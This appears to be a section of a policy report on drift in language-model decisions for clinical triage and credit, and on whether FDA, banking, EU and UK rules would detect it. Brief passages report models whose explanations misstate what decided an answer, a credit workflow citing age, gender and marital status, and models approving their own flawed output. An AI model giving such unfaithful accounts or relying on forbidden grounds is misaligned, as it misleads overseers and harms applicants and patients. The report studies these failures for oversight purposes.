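An institution can submit two versions of every case and have a person decide whenever the answers conflict. In Priest's comparisons, two versions of a complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. At those rates, a bank with 1,000 complaints would refer 26 to 63 of them to a person. It would also pay for a second version of each complaint and a second model decision on it.

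GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money varied across the 36 styles for 14.6% of complaints. Submitting two random versions of each complaint would reveal only about a quarter of these. Submitting all 36 would reveal the rest, but staff would then have to decide 146 of every 1,000 complaints instead of 38, or 229 if the bank used GPT-5-mini.

When a large fault has a known cause, it is better to fix the cause before referring cases to people. At the 41.33% conflict rate in the file-format study, referral would save hospital staff much less work than it would at a lower rate. Converting the files first would remove most of the conflicts at little cost, and staff could then concentrate on the cases that remained unstable.

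An institution could instead refer the cases the model is least certain about. Priest simulated this with the 20% of complaints Jev was least certain about, and detected no disparity between social styles. This is weak reassurance, because the test could have missed a disparity, and Priest cites earlier research in which declining to decide uncertain cases widened the gaps between groups. A lender should therefore check which applicants are referred, since they may wait longer for an answer.

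Vera Zúñiga's design refers individual questions to the clinician rather than whole cases. The clinician received 0.92 questions per case, compared with 1.78 if the system had asked about every missing input. Vera Zúñiga selected the cases so that half of the notes didn't settle the risk category, so the number in a real clinic could be quite different. Clinicians also can't always answer, and when the simulated clinician sometimes didn't know or made mistakes, the share of correct decisions fell to 87.0%, mainly because some cases stayed undecided. Placing patients in undecided cases in the highest risk category still possible kept under-triage very low, but it put roughly one patient in ten in too high a category, which would take up staff time.

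The person who decides a referred case should see both answers and the difference between the inputs.

### Stable but wrong

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by fixed criteria. Their selections were compared with a reference list from a standard statistics program. In one task, the models had to pick 20 genes from a group whose results were close to the cut-off for statistical significance. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, but GPT-5.2's overlap with it was only 0.14 (two lists of 20 with five genes in common would score the same), and Claude's was zero.

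Claude also scored zero on the simplest task and repeatedly named genes that weren't in the table, so it may not have read the table properly. It would still have scored perfectly on a repeat-run test.

Riasat also compared two wordings of a similar request. Claude's list stayed the same, while Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08. Judged by consistency alone, Claude would have looked like the best model and Gemini the worst. But some change was reasonable because the wordings weren't fully equivalent: one emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. The study used a single table of genes and no clinical decisions, and a few lines of ordinary code could do its task perfectly.

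Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied medical mistakes in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* but measured a different kind of consistency. They asked each of ten models to produce something that met a criterion, then asked the same model whether the output met it. In one test, the model rewrote an exam question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to solve it. They compared the results with how often each model repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed in earlier AI answers.

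More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. A rise of 0.1 in self-consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, however, the medical topics with higher self-consistency did not have significantly more mistakes. The evidence is therefore limited to differences between ten models, which could have many other causes.

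Much of the association also depended on one test, in which a model first gave an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judged that reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score well on self-consistency and also overlook a missing safety warning. The study gives hospitals a reason not to rely on a model's approval of its own triage advice as a safety check, but it doesn't show that giving equivalent patients the same advice makes a model more dangerous.

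## What do medical and financial rules ask of institutions that use these systems?

The main US and European rules on clinical and credit decisions do not expressly require an institution to check that equivalent inputs receive the same decision. Some of their other requirements, such as the duty to give true reasons for refusing a loan, could still reveal drift.

How much a rule helps also depends on its legal force. Institutions must follow statutes and regulations. Guidance explains how a regulator reads the law or what its examiners may look for, and an institution can usually depart from it without breaking the law. Researchers' proposals, such as Kellogg and colleagues' plan for hospitals to monitor abilities that several tasks share, have no legal force.

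### When is clinical software a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
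3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The criteria are law. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets them but isn't binding.

A language model that reads typed records can usually meet the first two criteria. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but software that analyses the scan itself is a device. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern is a device.

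Under the third criterion, the software should offer options and leave the judgement to the professional. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat qualifies. Software that gives a single answer fails this criterion, but the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

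Drift would be a problem for the developer of such a tool. If the tool recommends one antibiotic for a plain-text record and another for the same record as a CSV file, either one answer is wrong or more than one option is appropriate. An equivalence test could help show whether a tool should receive this leniency, although the FDA doesn't mention one here.

The exclusion covers only software for professionals. Software that advises patients or caregivers remains a device. The FDA addresses it in other policies, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce device requirements. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer tools and AI among the subjects the guidance leaves open.

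### What counts as independent review?

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who should use it, for which patients, what information it needs and how good that information must be. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm. The output should show the professional which input values are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

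That last recommendation could expose some of the worst failures in the file-format tests, where several workflows seem to have answered after losing part of a CSV file. If a tool displayed the fields that reached the model and marked the empty ones, a doctor might notice the missing data. Ordinary code would have to produce this display, because a model that never received a column of results can't be relied on to report that it is missing.

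The recommendation does not help when the model receives all the facts but weighs them differently. The doctor then sees one answer with a plausible basis, and in trials doctors often accepted wrong answers that came with a convincing citation.

The FDA also wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a practice guideline. A fixed scoring rule can show this exactly, but a language model's account of its own reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer. A developer could therefore supply every item on the FDA's list and still give doctors a false picture of why the tool recommended a drug.

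The wording of the law makes this easier, because the criterion depends on what the developer intends, not on whether doctors review the advice well. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets the criterion. A usability test could also measure drift with little extra work. The developer would show one group of doctors the tool's answer to a typed note and another group its answer to an exported table of the same facts, then compare the two groups' final decisions.

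The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also warns that automation bias grows in urgent situations. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may escape enforcement, but software that predicts that risk over the next 24 hours remains a device.

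A tool that ranks emergency patients would presumably count as a device for this reason. A tool that sorts routine messages is harder to classify, because a few of those messages will describe emergencies. Covington notes that the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical.

### What happens when the software changes?

A developer generally has to make a new submission to the FDA when it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews this plan in advance. A plan could require the developer to rerun a fixed set of cases after every update and report how many decisions changed.

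This would be a good way to catch drift after an update, but it applies only to devices, and few if any language models for clinical decisions are classed as devices. Software that meets all four criteria has no such plan, and neither does a general-purpose model that a hospital rents from a vendor.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals validate tools locally and continue to monitor them, with more effort for tools closer to patient care. However, a hospital could follow this advice by tracking accuracy alone, and so miss most drift.

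### The duty to explain a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or how to request them. The lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

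These duties apply whatever software the lender uses. If an applicant is refused mainly because a model weighed a late payment, but the letter lists a new job as the reason, the letter is inaccurate, even if the applicant did recently change jobs. Language models' explanations often list the wrong factor, so a lender that copies them into its letters risks breaking the rule.

The duty is much less useful for detecting drift between formats. Suppose the credit-card client had applied for a new loan from a US lender that used the Gemini workflow. With the Markdown file, the lender would have refused him and cited his late payment and revolving balance. Both reasons would have been specific and true to his record, and he could not have known that he would have got the loan with a JSON file. The format would have affected the outcome as much as any fact about him, but no lender would list it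 as a reason.

The letters also cover only unfavourable decisions. When given the JSON file, the workflow rated the client low-risk and cited his age, gender and marital status. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status and restricts how they use age. But an approved applicant receives no statement of reasons, so these citations would stay in the lender's log. Evidence drift in approvals can reveal that a model uses forbidden grounds, but someone at the lender would have to look for it.

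Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. A lender investigating its decisions later could rerun those applications in another format or on an updated model.

### What became of SR 11-7?

For 15 years, US banks checked their scoring models under guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

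The new guidance discusses how banks should test, validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors. But the regulators excluded generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also weaker than a rule. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they won't criticise a bank for not following it.

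Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers only part of some credit systems. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and a statistical scorecard then calculates the risk, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model, where any drift would arise. If the bank replaces the scorecard with fixed rules, the guidance covers neither part, because its definition also excludes deterministic rules.

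Banks still have to manage these risks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative tools remain subject to general expectations on governance and risk management, and Stanley (2026) makes the same point about banks' obligations in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is more critical, arguing that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

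The regulators said in April that they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

### The OCC's instructions to its examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers the AI that banks already use. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order published in October.

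The OCC (2026) wrote the framework for examiners who review how banks use AI, including for credit decisions. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. It creates no new requirements. The OCC tells examiners that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

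Examiners may sort uses of AI into four tiers based on seven factors, including how serious and reversible a decision is and how far the system acts alone. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Another factor is explainability, which includes whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for the letter it must send when it refuses credit.

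Several parts of the framework are relevant to drift between runs and after updates. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if new prompts, model updates or vendor modifications change its behaviour. To act on this, a bank would have to repeat its tests, and an examiner could reasonably ask for the repeat-run baseline.

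Changes to a vendor's product can be hard to see because, as Greenberg Traurig explains, many vendors build on another company's model. A bank may therefore depend on a company it has no contract with. The bank is still accountable, so it has a reason to demand that its vendor notify it of changes.

The OCC also suggests that banks monitor average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But a monitor that looks for alarming answers would miss silent drift.

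The framework calls for human oversight that goes beyond a signature. A reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an answer, and Greenberg Traurig notes that approving large numbers of cases can undermine the review. An underwriter who sees only one version of an application lacks the information to detect drift, even with ample time.

The framework's suggestions for correcting mistakes could have the largest practical effect. Under them, a bank may identify everyone affected by an AI system's failure, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the work is complete. To follow these suggestions, a lender that found its workflow misread JSON files would have to find every application that arrived as JSON, not just those from applicants who had complained, and rerun each one in a sound format. It could do this only if it had logged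 the format of each application.

The OCC says that AI can help banks serve customers "faster and more consistently". That may be true compared with human underwriters, but a bank that claims greater consistency should be able to show how often its decisions differ between equivalent applications.

State regulators have taken a similar approach. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. Federal regulators are also asking banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). An audit trail shows what a system did with only one version of a case,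 so it allows a later equivalence test but doesn't replace one.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding duty of consistency, but its main duties don't apply yet. The 2024 text's high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), AI that triages emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. The Omnibus, an amending law, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the main duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

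Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. They should also withstand errors and inconsistencies in their environment as far as possible. A workflow that reverses 40% of its decisions when the file format changes would be hard to call robust. But the Act sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't define which inputs count as equivalent, so a developer could argue that stable average accuracy is enough. Technical standards and regulators will have to settle whether it is.

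Other articles require that systems record events automatically and that people be able to oversee them. The article on oversight mentions automation bias. Institutions that use high-risk systems generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify that a credit or triage system's logs must contain the text that reached the model.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The restriction may therefore still apply when a bank employee approves whatever risk rating a language model produces.

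The court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a phone company's refusal to give a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be adequate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

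To answer that for a language model, a lender would have to change the facts in an application and rerun it. With little extra work, the lender could also rerun the original application with only the format changed. The ruling does not require this second test, because a file format isn't personal data.

The United Kingdom defines models more broadly than the new US guidance does. In a supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, included methods with qualitative inputs and outputs. This definition is broad enough to cover a language model that returns a recommendation instead of a number. The statement sets out how the banks it covers are expected to validate and monitor their models, but it isn't a law and doesn't require equivalence tests.

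### Which drift would each rule expose?

None of these texts uses the table's four kinds of drift, so the entries are judgements about what an institution would probably discover if it complied and did nothing more.

| Rule or guidance | Force | Equivalent inputs | Cited evidence | Repeated runs | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's independent-review criterion | Binding criterion, with nonbinding advice | Only if missing fields are visible | Rarely | No | No |
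| FDA's rules on device changes | Binding for devices | No | No | No | Often |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | If accuracy changes |
| Reasons for refusal, Regulation B | Binding | No | Only if the lender checks its reasons | No | No |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Nonbinding, excludes language models | No | No | No | No |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | For examiners, no new duties | If an examiner asks | If an examiner asks | Probably | Probably |
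| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2027 and 2028 | Depends on standards | Partly, through logs | Depends on standards | Often |
| GDPR and court rulings | Binding | No | Sometimes, after a request | No | No |

The rules best cover drift caused by updates, because regulators have long experience with products that change. Drift between equivalent inputs gets the least coverage, even though the tests of file formats and wording found large effects.

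### Are existing rules enough?

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The case for relying on existing rules is strongest for rules about results. A lender that discriminates or gives inaccurate reasons for a credit decision breaks the law whether the cause is a biased employee, a faulty parser or a new model. The lender also knows its files and customers better than a regulator does, so it can choose the most useful tests.

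A required test could even do harm. If the law set a maximum flip rate, institutions could pass by testing only easy cases or by converting every file to a format the model processed poorly. Small clinics and banks might spend money on a certificate and learn little from it.

Reworded versions would cause further arguments, because regulators would have to decide which ones were equivalent. A tool could fail a badly designed test by responding correctly to a medical difference between versions.

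The main weakness of the existing rules is that no one can enforce them until someone notices a fault, and the objections to a fixed pass mark, though good, don't address this. A refused applicant sees one letter and a patient receives one recommendation, and neither can submit the same case to the bank's or hospital's system in another format. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore hear very little about drift, even if it is common.

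A lender, for example, could check this with only 1,200 model requests by running 300 past applications in two formats, twice in each.

Existing rules already require institutions to spend effort on less direct evidence. For example, Regulation B requires a lender to keep an applicant's file for 25 months, but not to check whether a different copy of that file would have led to a different decision.

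A limited duty to test and report would avoid most of the problems with a pass mark. Regulators could require vendors or institutions to test every file format that a clinical or credit system accepts, before use and after each material change, and to report the flip rate alongside the repeat-run baseline and accuracy. Examiners would then decide whether the result was acceptable for that use. The accuracy figure would show them if a lender had standardised on a format that gives inaccurate results.

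The evidence does not yet support an equally firm duty covering changes in wording. Guidance could ask institutions to test a few changes that no competent professional would act on, such as capital letters and extra spaces, and leave anxious or uncertain language to clinical judgement. The narrow format test would still have caught the CSV failures, which caused the largest measured losses of accuracy.
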